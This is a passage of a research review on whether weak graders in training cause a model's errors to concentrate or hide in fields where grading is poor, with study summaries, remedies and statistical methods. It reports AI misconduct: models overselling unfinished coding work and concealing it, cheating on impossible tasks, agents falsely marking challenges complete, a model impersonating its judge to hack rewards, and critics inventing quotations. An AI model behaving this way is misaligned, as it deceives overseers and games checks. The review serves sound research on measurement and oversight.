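| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and search | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 |

The programming figures cannot be compared with the others because they give the share of responses that contained an invented package, function or similar mistake, while the other columns give the share of individual claims that contained errors.

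Without search, Opus made almost twice as many errors per claim in medicine as in law. With search, it made slightly fewer in medicine than in law. If weak medical graders had trained Opus to make careless claims about medicine, some of that tendency should have persisted with search. The result fits better with Opus having too little information about medical guidelines to cite them accurately.

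GPT-5.2's gap between medicine and law narrowed from 40 points to 13. Weak grading could explain the remaining 13 points, but Fan and colleagues point to differences in the sources the models used. GPT-5.2 found more research papers, many of them PDFs that it could not open from the search results, while Claude relied more on encyclopedic sources. Both models now have successors, so the exact rates are out of date.

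Search also changed which mistakes remained. On research questions, the share of GPT-5.2's claims with a faulty reference fell from 28.1% to 6.4%, while the share with content the source did not support fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%. Unsupported content was 2.6 times as common as faulty references without search and 8 times as common with it. Anyone can check whether a source exists, but judging whether it supports a technical claim requires reading and understanding it. A larger share of the remaining errors was therefore the kind that non-experts miss, and search, rather than any grader, caused this shift.

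### Obscure facts

Fan and colleagues also ran a smaller test to separate the effect of the field from the effect of obscurity. They asked 350 short questions about extremely obscure or invented things in art, geography, history, research and science. This time, errors did not seem to depend on the field.

The result is consistent with the large gaps in the main test. If fields differ mainly in how much text about them a model has seen, making every question obscure should remove most of the difference. But obscure questions also removed most differences between graders, since hardly anyone could judge an answer about a little-known painting in a local gallery without looking it up. The result therefore doesn't rule out an effect of weak grading on ordinary questions. The test also left out law and medicine.

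Within art and research, the models did worse on real but obscure works than on invented ones, where they more often declined to answer. Fan and colleagues suspect that a model has usually seen some trace of an obscure work, so it guesses, but has seen too little to guess correctly.

Obscurity can also matter when a model reads information instead of recalling it. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) studied six research agents, systems that search the web repeatedly and write a report. For each agent, they grouped the retrieved passages by content. Among the groups most relevant to the question, the agents ignored 84% of the small ones and 74% of the large ones. They were thus more likely to ignore information that appeared in only a few passages, even though it was nearly as relevant as information that appeared in many.

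This study did not compare fields, and its 100 tasks were unusually hard. Two other agents had made many errors on 75 of them, and the researchers had altered the other 25 so that they had no answer. But if the pattern holds more generally, search will help less with thinly documented subjects than with popular ones, and that alone could sustain a gap between fields.

### Why the fields are hard to compare

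With a rare disease, several possible causes of model error occur together. Few doctors know enough about the disease to grade an answer, few web pages describe it, the diagnosis is difficult, and no program can check the result. Even a model trained only to predict text, without any grading, would make more mistakes about this disease than about the common cold.

The lack of automatic checks limits how much developers can train a model in a field. They can cheaply run a program's tests millions of times, so they can train a model far more on programming than on rare diseases. Errors would then concentrate in rare diseases even if every medical grader were excellent, because there would still be too few graders.

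Comparing a model's error rates before and after training removes some of these problems, because a field's initial difficulty no longer counts as evidence. But the comparison doesn't show that weak graders caused the change, as two recent training studies illustrate.

### A changed mix of errors under a strict grader

Woodward, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory*, trained a seven-billion-parameter model on problems from the physics of particles and forces. The model had to write its final answer as a short Python function. A program compared the function's output with the correct values, usually for five inputs, and accepted differences of at most a millionth, so a wrong answer had almost no chance of passing, whatever the mistake.

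Woodward and colleagues then collected 100 attempts at each of 80 problems and studied the 20 problems on which the model had improved most. Reinforcement learning had cut wrong attempts on these problems from 1,378 to 480. Major factual errors, such as misremembering a law of physics or misreading the problem, fell from 0.59 to 0.37 per wrong attempt. The rates of other kinds of error per wrong attempt stayed about the same.

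They also trained a second copy of the model to imitate a larger model's correct solutions. On the 20 problems where this copy improved most, wrong attempts fell from 1,499 to 493. Ten problems were on both lists, which allows a direct comparison.

| Ten shared problems | Before training | After reinforcement learning | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong attempts out of 1,000 | 721 | 240 | 214 |
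| Major factual errors per wrong attempt | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Major mathematical errors per wrong attempt | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.60 |

Multiplying the rows shows that reinforcement learning cut major factual errors from about 400 to 70 and major mathematical errors from about 360 to 150. Mathematical errors therefore went from slightly less common than factual ones to more than twice as common. The grader rejected every answer that came out wrong and never looked at the algebra, so this shift does not show that it was bad at spotting algebra mistakes.

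Woodward and colleagues attribute the shift to difficulty. Training fixed factual mistakes more readily, so most remaining failures were on harder problems where the calculation was the obstacle. The study has two limitations, since a language model classified the errors and selecting the most improved problems exaggerates the overall gains. Neither limitation seems likely to explain a shift this large, which appeared with both training methods. Errors can therefore concentrate without any weakness in the grader.

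### More errors without a grader

Errors can also become more common after training in which nobody grades the model's answers. In *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, Li and Liu (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model to imitate about 1,000 examples of financial writing. They trained a second version on a further 2,500 examples of financial questions and arithmetic. The original model and both trained versions then summarised 240 financial texts, and a program checked the summaries for numbers and claims that were not in the source texts.

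| Summaries containing | Original model | Financial writing | Writing, questions and arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| An invented amount with a currency | 5.4% | 82.5% | 90.8% |
| An invented amount without a currency | 3.3% | 34.6% | 45.8% |
| An unsupported claim such as "revenue increased" | 17.9% | 3.8% | 13.3% |

The rows are ordered from the easiest errors to detect to the hardest. Li and Liu conclude that training made all three worse, although the measured rate in the last row fell. They attribute the original model's 17.9% to the program, which often flagged accurate paraphrases, and estimate the true rate was near zero.

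The trained models had memorised stock phrases. The figure "USD 3.3 billion" appeared in 37% of the first trained version's summaries, regardless of the company. When the source text contained no amounts, the original model invented a currency amount in under 1% of summaries, while the first trained version did so in 97%. The trained model seems to have learned to include such figures in financial summaries without learning to take them from the source.

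The first version's summaries fell from 4.7 to 1.6 on a five-point automatic quality score, while its lists of key points rose from 3.8 to 4.9. Training had therefore shifted errors from the lists to the summaries. But no grader had rewarded the invented numbers, and the errors that increased most were the easiest to spot, since anyone with the original text could have caught them.

Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, found that models trained with rewards for correct final answers made more factual errors on three general tests than comparable models without this training. In 200 cases where DeepSeek-R1 was wrong and its non-reasoning counterpart was right, most errors came from faulty reasoning steps, which the reward did not cover.

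This looks like errors moving to the part of an answer that nobody grades. But smaller models that only imitated DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, and were not rewarded themselves, also made more errors. They may have copied habits that rewards created in DeepSeek-R1, or long reasoning may create more chances for mistakes. The tests did not compare fields, so they cannot show whether the errors were worse where graders knew less.

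### Overselling on hard-to-check tasks

In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research describes a pattern that is harder to explain by a shortage of training text. Greenblatt reports that models often stop early and claim to have finished, fail to mention problems, and make careless work look thorough. This happened mostly on tasks that were large or difficult, outside ordinary software engineering, or hard to check with a program.

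In one case, Greenblatt asked Claude Opus 4.5 to convert a codebase to a style of programming that would let users interrupt the program at various points. The model wrote new versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones, and it added no way to interrupt anything. The existing tests still passed because they ran the old code. In its report, the model described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked directly whether it had done the conversion, it replied that it had not.

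Greenblatt found such admissions typical. A model that fails because it lacks knowledge usually can't correct itself just because someone asks, so these models probably had the information and left it out. However, Greenblatt notes that a model asked to look for issues sometimes assumes there must be one.

Greenblatt's main explanation is poor grading of hard-to-check tasks in training. If a grader sees a confident report and cannot easily tell that a step is missing, a model scores higher by skipping a step that might visibly fail than by attempting it. The models did tend to skip the parts they were more likely to get wrong, especially parts a program could not readily check. They also avoided testing whether a whole program worked and preferred narrow tests that were almost sure to pass. If Greenblatt is right, training led the models both to leave more work unfinished and to do more to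 conceal it.

Other features of training could also reward finishing early, such as a penalty for length or a cutoff for attempts that exceed the amount of text a model can process. Opus 4.5 often declared a task finished just before reaching that limit. These incentives would not depend on what the grader knows, but they would not explain why the reports don't mention the missing work.

Greenblatt's evidence is personal experience, mostly with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and reports from other users. Greenblatt often lets agents work unsupervised for long periods on tasks near the limit of their ability, and expects far fewer problems for people who work closely with a model on ordinary programming. The hard-to-check tasks were therefore often also long, difficult and unsupervised. This kind of overlap also complicates comparisons between fields. Greenblatt did not compare a model before and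 after training.

Greenblatt says it is often unclear whether a failure reflects a bad habit or a lack of ability, and calls the explanations guesses. It is also unclear how much of the problem would remain if developers graded their current training tasks perfectly. Some users told Greenblatt that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, oversells less but is also less capable on tasks that are loosely specified or hard to check.

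Using a second model as a reviewer helped, but the first model's write-up often misled it. Reviewers were much more likely to miss cheating when Greenblatt didn't tell them what kind to look for. Their ratings could also be a poor guide to real progress, partly because runs that cheated achieved less but looked better. Error surveys that rely on model judges could therefore underestimate the problem on the tasks where it is worst.

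### Newer models and forecasts

Opus 4.6 left fewer tasks badly unfinished than Opus 4.5. Greenblatt thinks this was mostly because it can process five times as much text, so the problem sets in later. Opus 4.6 also cheated more, in well over half of attempts on some kinds of task, but Greenblatt had started giving models tasks that invite cheating around when it came out.

Anthropic described its next major model, Claude Mythos Preview, as its best-aligned by a significant margin. Greenblatt, who had only the published evidence, guessed that the improvement was real but modest. When given impossible tasks and clearly told not to cheat, the model still cheated about 20% of the time, much like earlier models. Greenblatt also argues that a fixed set of tests can make newer models look better than they are, because the problems appear mostly near the limit of a model's ability, and that limit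 keeps rising.

One reader replied with similar cases from AI Village, a project where AI agents pursue goals in public. Agents there had marked hacking challenges as completed without solving them and had used a chess engine in a tournament they were meant to play themselves. A computer can score both activities, so agents also cheat on tasks that can be checked automatically. But a program that records only whether a challenge is marked as complete is also a weak grader, since it doesn't check how the agent reached that result.

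Greenblatt estimated about a 70% chance that within a year (by April 2027) the problems would be greatly reduced, or at least no longer among the main obstacles to using the models, and about a 45% chance that they would be virtually gone. Both forecasts concern tasks as hard for the models of that time as Greenblatt's were for Opus. Greenblatt was less confident of improvement in overselling than in stopping early.

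Greenblatt thinks similar problems will very likely persist on tasks where experts often disagree and checking the work is almost as hard as doing it. Companies have a strong commercial reason to fix the failures that customers notice, but less reason to fix the rest. If both predictions come true, overselling will become rarer overall, but a growing share of it will occur in work that even experts struggle to check.

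## What happens when the grader is improved where it is weak

An experiment that changes only the grading can separate the effect of grading from other causes of error, which a survey of error rates can't do. If weak grading causes a model's medical errors, training the same model with better medical grading should reduce those errors more than its errors in history. Studies have tested several ways to improve grading, mostly to get better overall results. None of them improved the grading in one field and compared how the trained model's errors changed across fields, but several ran part of that experiment.

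### Asking the right grader

A developer can improve grading without hiring anyone new by sending each question to the grader who knows most about it. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, simulated four teachers who each knew one part of a task well. The tasks were balancing a pole on a cart and making a simple figure walk. Teachers compared pairs of short clips of the learner's behaviour, and the chance that a teacher preferred the first clip was

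exp(β × r₁) ÷ (exp(β × r₁) + exp(β × r₂))

where r₁ and r₂ are the clips' true values and β is the teacher's expertise on that pair. If the first clip is worth two points more, a teacher with a β of 1 prefers it 88% of the time, and a teacher with a β of 0.1 prefers it 55% of the time.

The walking figure ended with an average reward of 259 when the learner asked a random teacher each time, and 890 when the learner always asked the teacher with the highest β. The reward for balancing the pole rose from 396 to 756, though it varied widely across the five runs.

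The learner could see each teacher's β, which no developer knows for real people. Some pairs fell outside every teacher's expertise, and choosing between teachers doesn't help with those. The rewards cover the whole task, so they don't show whether the learner improved most where the random teachers had been weakest. The simulated teachers made random mistakes outside their own areas, whereas real non-experts may systematically prefer polished wrong answers.

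### Estimating who is reliable

Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, estimate reliability without any gold labels. Their method applies to people who label training examples by choosing from K options. It assumes that

chance of a label = β × the model's probability for that label + (1 − β) ÷ K

where β is the labeller's reliability, from 0 (guessing) to 1. Training adjusts the model and every labeller's β together until the labels people actually gave become as likely as possible. If someone's labels fit the pattern that the model is learning, their β rises. If the labels look random, β falls towards zero and they stop influencing the model.

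The method raised a small model's accuracy from 84.7% to 92.4% on Wikipedia comments that crowdworkers had labelled as personal attacks or not. Ghiasvand and colleagues had deliberately combined the most and least accurate workers, which left a lot of room for improvement. The method made almost no difference on a dataset from trained raters of similar quality, as one would expect if the gains came from discounting bad labels.

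Rating each labeller with a single overall score fails when labellers are experts in different fields. Suppose three labellers are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 10% of the time in the other two. All three average about 37%, so weighting them by overall score gives them equal weight in every field, even though each field has an expert. Dropping any of them would remove a field's only expert.

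Ghiasvand and colleagues simulated this arrangement with three sets of questions and learned a separate β for each person on each set. With their largest model, overall accuracy rose from 54.9% to 61.4%, about two thirds of the way to the 64.8% reached with gold labels. Accuracy rose by about 3, 8 and 13 points on the three sets. The labels were equally poor on all three, so these differences don't show that better grading helps most where grading was worst. The baseline was training that ignored who gave each label, so the gains also don't show whether a separate β for each set works better than a single β per person.

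Separate reliability scores for each field work only if someone has sorted the questions into the right fields. A cardiologist may know little about skin disease, and one score for medicine would hide that. Ghiasvand and colleagues suggest making reliability depend on the content of each question but leave this to future work.

Other researchers have applied single scores to comparisons of chatbot answers. *RE-PO* (2025) learned a score for each of 227 real people and raised Llama-3-8B's length-adjusted win rate on a general test from 36.7% to 41.1%. An overall gain like this could come mostly from fields where many of the graders were already competent.

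### Giving the judge tools

When no available grader knows a field, tools can supply some of the missing knowledge. Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, built a model judge that first assesses whether two answers contain facts, code or mathematics worth checking. It then looks up each factual claim on the web or runs code, and uses the results to pick the better answer. If no tool seems useful, an ordinary judge picks instead.

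| How often the judge picked the better answer | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers, simple instructions | 63% | 81% |
| Long factual answers, detailed instructions | 78% | 80% |
| Hard programming problems, detailed instructions | 38% | 72% |

On long factual answers, better instructions alone produced most of the improvement that the tools did. The instructions included having the judge write its own answer first. Three human non-experts picked the better answer about 77% of the time when they didn't call a tie.

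The programming result matters more for migration. A judge that is right 38% of the time does worse than a coin toss, so training on its verdicts would tend to increase errors, while training with the tool-using judge would tend to reduce them. However, GPT-4 wrote all the wrong programs and the right ones came from an existing dataset, so the judges, also GPT models, may have preferred GPT-4's style. In real training, the right and wrong answers usually come from the same model.

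Tools helped less on mathematics problems that GPT-4o had failed to solve. Accuracy stayed around 56%, and a GPT-4o judge with detailed instructions and no tools did better than any judge with tools. Code can check a calculation, but the judge still has to identify which calculation the problem requires.

On chat and safety questions, which the tools were not meant for, accuracy fell by less than two points. On simple programming, where strong judges were already right more than 97% of the time, it fell by up to nine points. So the tools mostly helped where the judge was weak and sometimes reduced accuracy where it was strong. An experiment on expertise needs this pattern, but Findeis and colleagues measured it only in the judge and did not train a model on the verdicts. Such training would be practical, since *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a family of reward models, already used models with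 web search to label its more complex comparisons.

### Adding a critic

Another way to help a judge is to have a critic look for mistakes. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tests this during training. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model judge supplies the reward. One model solves a competition-style mathematics problem, then the same model, with different instructions, writes a short critique. A weaker judge reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. If six votes accept it, the solver's reward is 0.75 and the critic's is 0.25. Training improves the model in both roles and never uses the answer key.

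Without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising while accuracy fell. The model learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or the critic, and was doing so about 90% of the time when training was 30% complete. With a critic, the judge could tell right answers from wrong ones for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak. Peak accuracy was 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with one, and 77.3% with the answer key, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The stability probably matters more than the two extra points, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has started to fall.

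Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than 50 words. Letting the solver reply to the critique had not helped the ordinary judge, but it improved the weakened judge's accuracy enough to nearly make up for the weakening. Help therefore mattered more when the grader was worse, as the hypothesis predicts. But the experiment compared two judges on the same kind of problem, and the weaker one had the same knowledge but less chance to reason.

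The critic can also mislead the judge. In early runs without a word limit, it wrote long critiques and won almost every time. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they leave less room to explain a subtle mistake. With the weakened judge, the critic invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem. A judge can check such accusations against the text, but a layperson often can't check a false objection to medical advice. Because one model plays both roles, the critic may also share the solver's misconceptions.

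Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when a critic improves a weak judge's labels on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. They compared debate with a format in which only the model that wrote the answer argues for it. Debate helped in three of five pairings of a strong model with a weaker judge. In those three, the judge's false-positive rate fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, and it rejected about as many right answers as before. If a grader accepts 90% of right answers, selecting the answers it accepts multiplies the odds of a right answer by 2.25 when its false-positive rate is 40%, and by 2.9 when that rate is 31%.

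In the two failed pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge relied on the critique instead of checking the answer. In a sample of one judge's correct verdicts, the judge had checked the answer itself in 67 to 82% of cases without a critic but only 16 to 31% with one. Both failures were in programming, but so was one of the successes, so the field did not determine whether debate worked. A critic seems to help only if it knows more than the judge and the judge can verify its claims. Lay graders may be unable to verify those claims in the fields where they need the most help.

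Five pairings are too few to establish this as a rule, and Elasky and colleagues did not train models on the labels. They also found that replies after the first critique added nothing, but note that such replies might still be useful in training.

### Varying the checklist

A developer can also make a weak grader harder to exploit without improving its judgment. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models with checklists and ignored a random 30% or 50% of the items at each step. They scored all answers to the same prompt on the same remaining items, so the scores stayed comparable. A model that opens every answer with a tidy summary to satisfy "well-organised" gets no credit for the summary whenever that item is missing.

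GPT-4o-mini supplied the rewards, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge, the gold labels. Late in training, ignoring half of the items raised the gold score of an eight-billion-parameter model from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. The best scores during training hardly differed, so the method mainly slowed the later decline. The science score fell 16.4 points from its peak with the method, compared with 21.5 points without it.

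The table shows the share of items that the stronger judge marked as met at the end.

| Kind of item | All items used | Half ignored |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine: clinical content | 50.2% | 54.1% |
| Medicine: awareness of context (part of clinical content) | 31.3% | 44.0% |
| Medicine: communication | 35.4% | 35.9% |
| Science: comparisons | 41.9% | 55.9% |
| Science: limitations | 52.4% | 64.8% |
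| Science: examples | 59.5% | 63.4% |
| Science: citations | 0.5% | 0.5% |

Most of the gains were on items that require substance, which is encouraging because such items are harder to satisfy with a template. In medicine, the largest gain was on the kind of item where the ordinary model did worst. But in science, the ordinary model did worst on citations, and those did not improve. A four-billion-parameter model gained only half a point on awareness of context. Yang and colleagues also ran each setting only once.

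Science improved more than medicine, even though the judge, GPT-4o-mini, was slightly weaker in medicine. Without dropout, it wrongly credited 40% of items in medicine and 37% in science. This is only weak evidence against the hypothesis, because each field had its own model and test, and dropout does not give the judge knowledge it lacked.

If the developer ignores each item independently with a probability of 50%, two items that cover nearly the same thing are both ignored only a quarter of the time. Ignoring similar items together raises this to half the time, and doing so improved the gold scores further. Giving more weight to the items that best separated the answers led to a worse medical score than ordinary training, perhaps because those were the items the model was learning to exploit.

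### Training only on confident labels

The last remedy discards the grader's low-confidence judgments. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, trained a very small model on 30% of a set of human preferences and used it to label the rest. They measured its confidence as the difference between its scores for the two answers, then trained a larger model on the 30% of its labels with the highest confidence.

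They then counted how often a separate reward model preferred the trained model's answers to those it gave before preference training. On comparisons about harmlessness, the confident labels beat the full set of human labels for both pairs of models tested (72.3% against 69.2%, and 70.6% against 65.7%). On helpfulness they did about as well, and on the two combined they did worse. Keeping every label but weighting it by confidence worked better, beating the full human set in seven of eight comparisons. The weight is

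2 × (p − 0.5)

where p is the small model's estimated probability that its preferred answer is better. A label with a p of 95% gets a weight of 0.9, and one with a p of 55% gets 0.1.

Both versions could leave a model with almost no training in the fields where the grader is weak. Suppose a grader labels 1,000 pairs of history answers and 1,000 pairs of medical answers, and is confident about 500 of the history pairs and 100 of the medical ones. Those 600 are the most confident 30% of all labels. If the model trains only on them, medicine's share of the training data falls from a half to a sixth.

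How much harm it does to leave out the 900 medical labels depends on how accurate they would have been. If they would have been slightly better than chance, the model misses an opportunity to improve, and its errors concentrate in medicine. If they would have been worse than chance, leaving them out prevents errors from migrating. Leaving them out also avoids the refusals that Yue and Vance's strict judges caused by rejecting answers they were unsure of.

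Filtering labels by the grader's confidence works only if its confidence is low when it is likely to be wrong. A grader that shares a misconception with the model may be confident and wrong, so filtering would keep its most harmful labels. The main results of Afzali and colleagues compare datasets, not fields, so they don't show how often this happens or which fields lose the most labels.

A similar risk arises when developers discard ties. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates the true preference from several people's judgments and drops a comparison if the estimate is a tie. If people call more ties in subjects they don't understand, those subjects will lose the most data.

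A developer could instead keep the 30% of pairs in each field where the grader's confidence is highest. In the example, that would keep 300 medical pairs, but the grader's confidence would be low on 200 of them. Those 200 would be good ones for a specialist to check.

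## How to measure whether training moves errors

Yue and Vance came closest to a direct test when they changed a grader's verdicts on a few questions about former states and left the rest unchanged. A similar study could compare whole fields of expertise. It would need a model to train, graders who know some fields better than others, and a few thousand questions whose gold labels the graders never see.

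### Start with the graders

Before training, researchers sample the model's answers in each field and obtain gold labels for them. The graders then judge the same answers with the time limit and information they will have during training. Comparing their verdicts with the gold labels gives a true-positive rate, a false-positive rate and a Youden's index (J) for each field.

Estimating a false-positive rate requires experts to check many answers, because only wrong answers count towards it. It takes about 96 wrong answers to estimate a rate near 50% to within 10 points. If the model gets 30% of medical questions wrong, experts have to check about 320 medical answers to find that many, or 960 if it gets 10% wrong.

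Researchers can then write down their predictions before training. If J is positive but lower in medicine than in history, errors should concentrate in medicine. If J is negative in medicine, errors should also migrate there. It also helps to calculate the rates for common kinds of mistake, because an average can hide a kind that graders nearly always accept. Lyu and colleagues did this to measure exposure.

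### One number for each claim

After training, the model answers questions in both fields again, and researchers report one number for each claim. The table shows these numbers for the earlier two-field example, in which the model starts with a 30% error rate in both fields and history has a good grader.

| Claim | What to report | Lax medical grader | Misled medical grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration | Medicine's share of all errors | 50% → 83% | 50% → 89% |
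| Migration | Change in medicine's error rate | −7.8 points | +6.4 points |
| Concealment | Change in the medical grader's false-positive rate | 0 | 0 |

The last row is zero only because the example assumes that a grader is equally likely to accept any wrong answer in a field.

A common way to summarise a before-and-after comparison of two groups is the difference-in-differences:

(weak field after − weak field before) − (strong field after − strong field before)

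With the lax grader, this is (22.2 − 30) − (4.5 − 30) = −7.8 + 25.5 = 17.7 points. Medicine improved by 7.8 points and history by 25.5, so medicine fell 17.7 points behind without any migration of errors. Reporting only the 17.7-point figure could give the impression that medical answers got worse.

The gap in percentage points also depends on each field's initial error rate. If errors fall from 40% to 20% in history and from 10% to 5% in medicine, the difference-in-differences is 15 points, although both rates have halved and medicine's share of errors is still 20%. The selection formula is a reason to compare odds as well. In the earlier example, training multiplies the odds of a right answer by 9 in history and by 1.5 in medicine, whatever the initial error rates.

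Researchers can measure concealment by having the same graders judge a shuffled mix of wrong answers from before and after training, without telling them which is which. The graders' false-positive rate may rise because the wrong answers became more convincing, or because the model learned the easier questions and its remaining errors are on questions that graders always found hard. To control for the second cause, Wen and colleagues counted only questions that both versions of their model got wrong. Reporting the rate for those questions alongside the overall rate shows how much of the rise comes from the change in questions.

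### A twin run with gold labels

Medicine may be harder to learn, so a difference-in-differences of 17.7 points doesn't show that the medical grader caused the gap. To find out, researchers can train a second copy of the same starting model with the same questions and settings, but use gold labels to reward it in both fields.

Suppose the twin ends with 18% errors in medicine and 4% in history. Its own difference-in-differences is 14 points, so most of the gap would have appeared with perfect grading, and weak grading added only 3.7 points. If the twin instead ends with 5% errors in medicine, weak grading accounts for 16.7 of the 17.7 points. Since both runs start from the same model, the error rates before training cancel out, which leaves

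effect of weak grading = (medicine, graded run − medicine, twin) − (history, graded run − history, twin)

To test whether training moves errors, researchers still need the error rates from before training, because a trained model can make more medical errors than its comparison model but fewer than it made at the start.

The twin run shows what weak grading did in medicine, but not whether equally weak grading would have done the same in history. Medical questions might have longer answers, or the model might start with more misconceptions about medicine for a weak grader to reinforce. With only two fields, researchers can't separate the effects of such differences from the effect of the difference in grading.

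Researchers could separate the effect of weak grading from differences between fields by assigning grader quality to fields at random. With eight fields, they could draw four at random for weak grading in each run and give the other four strong grading. Over many runs, every field would receive both kinds of grading, so they could compare errors in medicine under weak grading with errors in medicine under strong grading. A few runs with strong grading everywhere would show whether weak grading in some fields also harms the others.

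A model judge makes this practical, because researchers can show it the correct answers in some fields and withhold them in others. In the fields without answers, the judge then makes its own mistakes rather than ones the researchers invented. The researchers would have to measure J in every field with and without the correct answers, since withholding them has little effect where the judge already knows the subject.

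Repeating runs matters as much as adding questions. In one of Yue and Vance's settings, runs that differed only by chance led to very different refusal rates. Adding a thousand test questions would have made the measurement of each run's rate more precise, but would not have helped predict the next run's rate.

### How many answers experts must check

Comparing two error rates, p₁ and p₂, with the usual 5% significance level and 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists) requires this many answers per group, according to the formula in *Sample Size for Comparing Two Groups*:

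n = (1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)))² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p̄ is the average of the two rates. Telling 10% errors from 15% takes about 680 expert-checked answers per group. Telling 10% from 20% takes only 201, according to a table from a Cambridge research unit, MRC CBU's *Sample sizes required per group for 80 power with a two-tailed test*.

Measuring a difference-in-differences takes more answers because it combines the random error of four groups. At similar error rates, detecting a difference-in-differences of 5 points takes about 1,400 answers per group, or 5,500 in total. If an expert needs ten minutes per answer, that is more than 900 hours of work. Detecting the example's 17.7-point gap would take only about 160 answers per group.

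Testing both versions of the model on the same questions reduces the number of questions needed, because a question that both get right or both get wrong adds little noise to the comparison. Suppose one version gets 15% of questions wrong, the other gets 10% wrong, and 8% are questions that both get wrong. About 280 questions are then enough, instead of about 680 separate ones for each version. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which such pairing made a comparison several times more powerful.

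It also cites a 2026 finding by Messing that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. One common cause is that related observations, such as several answers to the same question or several judges' votes on the same answer, are treated as independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared two sets of responses using ten model judges. In up to 28% of their samples, the difference was significant when they counted every vote separately, but not when they counted each pair of responses once.

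Testing many fields creates another risk of false alarms. Ten fields can be paired in 45 ways, so about two pairs will differ significantly by chance even if grading has no effect. *evalci* (2026), a free Python library for comparing models, corrects for this across every comparison, including those a researcher might prefer not to report. It also calculates sample sizes.

### Correcting for an imperfect auditor

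Researchers who can't afford thousands of expert labels can have an auditor, usually a strong model that plays no part in training, check most of the answers. The auditor makes mistakes too. If it accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, and 70% of the answers are right, it accepts 0.9 × 70% + 0.3 × 30%, or 72%. The Rogan–Gladen formula, which epidemiologists developed for imperfect medical tests, reverses this calculation:

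share right = (share accepted − false-positive rate) ÷ J

Here the formula gives (0.72 − 0.30) ÷ 0.6, or 70%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the formula to model judges and shows how to calculate the estimate's margin of error.

Without the correction, an auditor can create the pattern the study is meant to detect. The raw verdicts show each change in accuracy multiplied by the auditor's J. If a model improves by 20 points in both history and medicine, an auditor with a J of 0.9 in history and 0.3 in medicine will report gains of 18 and 6 points. Medicine will then seem to have improved by 12 points less than history.

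The correction can also give wrong results if the auditor's rates change during training, as they will if errors become harder to spot. Suppose 30% of medical answers are wrong both before and after training, but the auditor's false-positive rate rises from 30% to 50%, so it now accepts 78% of answers. The formula gives the correct error rate of 30% with the new rates, but 20% with the old ones, which falsely suggests that the model improved. Experts therefore have to check a sample from each field both before and after training.

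In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), a model judge marked two models' answers to biology questions and ranked the models in the wrong order. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. The judge's J was only 0.09 for Gemma's answers, against 0.38 for Qwen's. Correcting both models' scores with the same rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a margin of error that excluded the true difference. With separate rates for each model, the margin of error ran from Gemma being 64 points behind to 53 points ahead.

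Fiedler got better results from another method, called PPI++. It starts from the share of right answers in the expert-checked sample, then adjusts it:

share right = share right in the sample + λ × (share accepted overall − share accepted in the sample)

The weight λ shrinks towards zero when the auditor is poor, so the estimate then relies mainly on the experts' verdicts. On the biology questions, this method put Gemma ahead by about 15 points instead of 4.8.

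Even if researchers measure the auditor's rates properly, a mediocre auditor may not save any expert time. Suppose experts calibrate an auditor with a J of 0.6 by checking 200 answers, 140 of which are right. By Lee and colleagues' formula, the corrected error rate then has a margin of error of about 8 points either way, however many other answers the auditor checks. Counting the errors in those 200 answers directly gives a margin of about 6 points. With an auditor that accepts 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, the margin would be about 3 points. Auditors therefore help most in fields where they are strong, and a study that covers fields where they are weak will probably have to use most of its expert time there.

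The formula gives no usable estimate when the judge finds no defects or when its rates rest on too few labelled examples. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle transactions, a judge reported no defects in a batch where people later confirmed 23. No correction can recover the number of defects from a count of zero. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one of the judge's rates for a film catalogue was based on three labelled examples, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

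An auditor validated on all the data together can still mismeasure the difference between fields. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, Crayton (2026) tested an automatic scorer that looked for unsupported claims in models' responses to different prompts. Its overall score was 0.916, where 1 is perfect, but the share of sound responses it wrongly flagged ranged from 3% to 33% across prompts. With only 48 responses per prompt, this range could be partly due to chance. In a larger matched sample, the scorer's results differed by 9.3 points between two prompts, while reference labels from another model differed by 2.3. Crayton recommends validating the exact difference a study will report, which here is the difference between fields.

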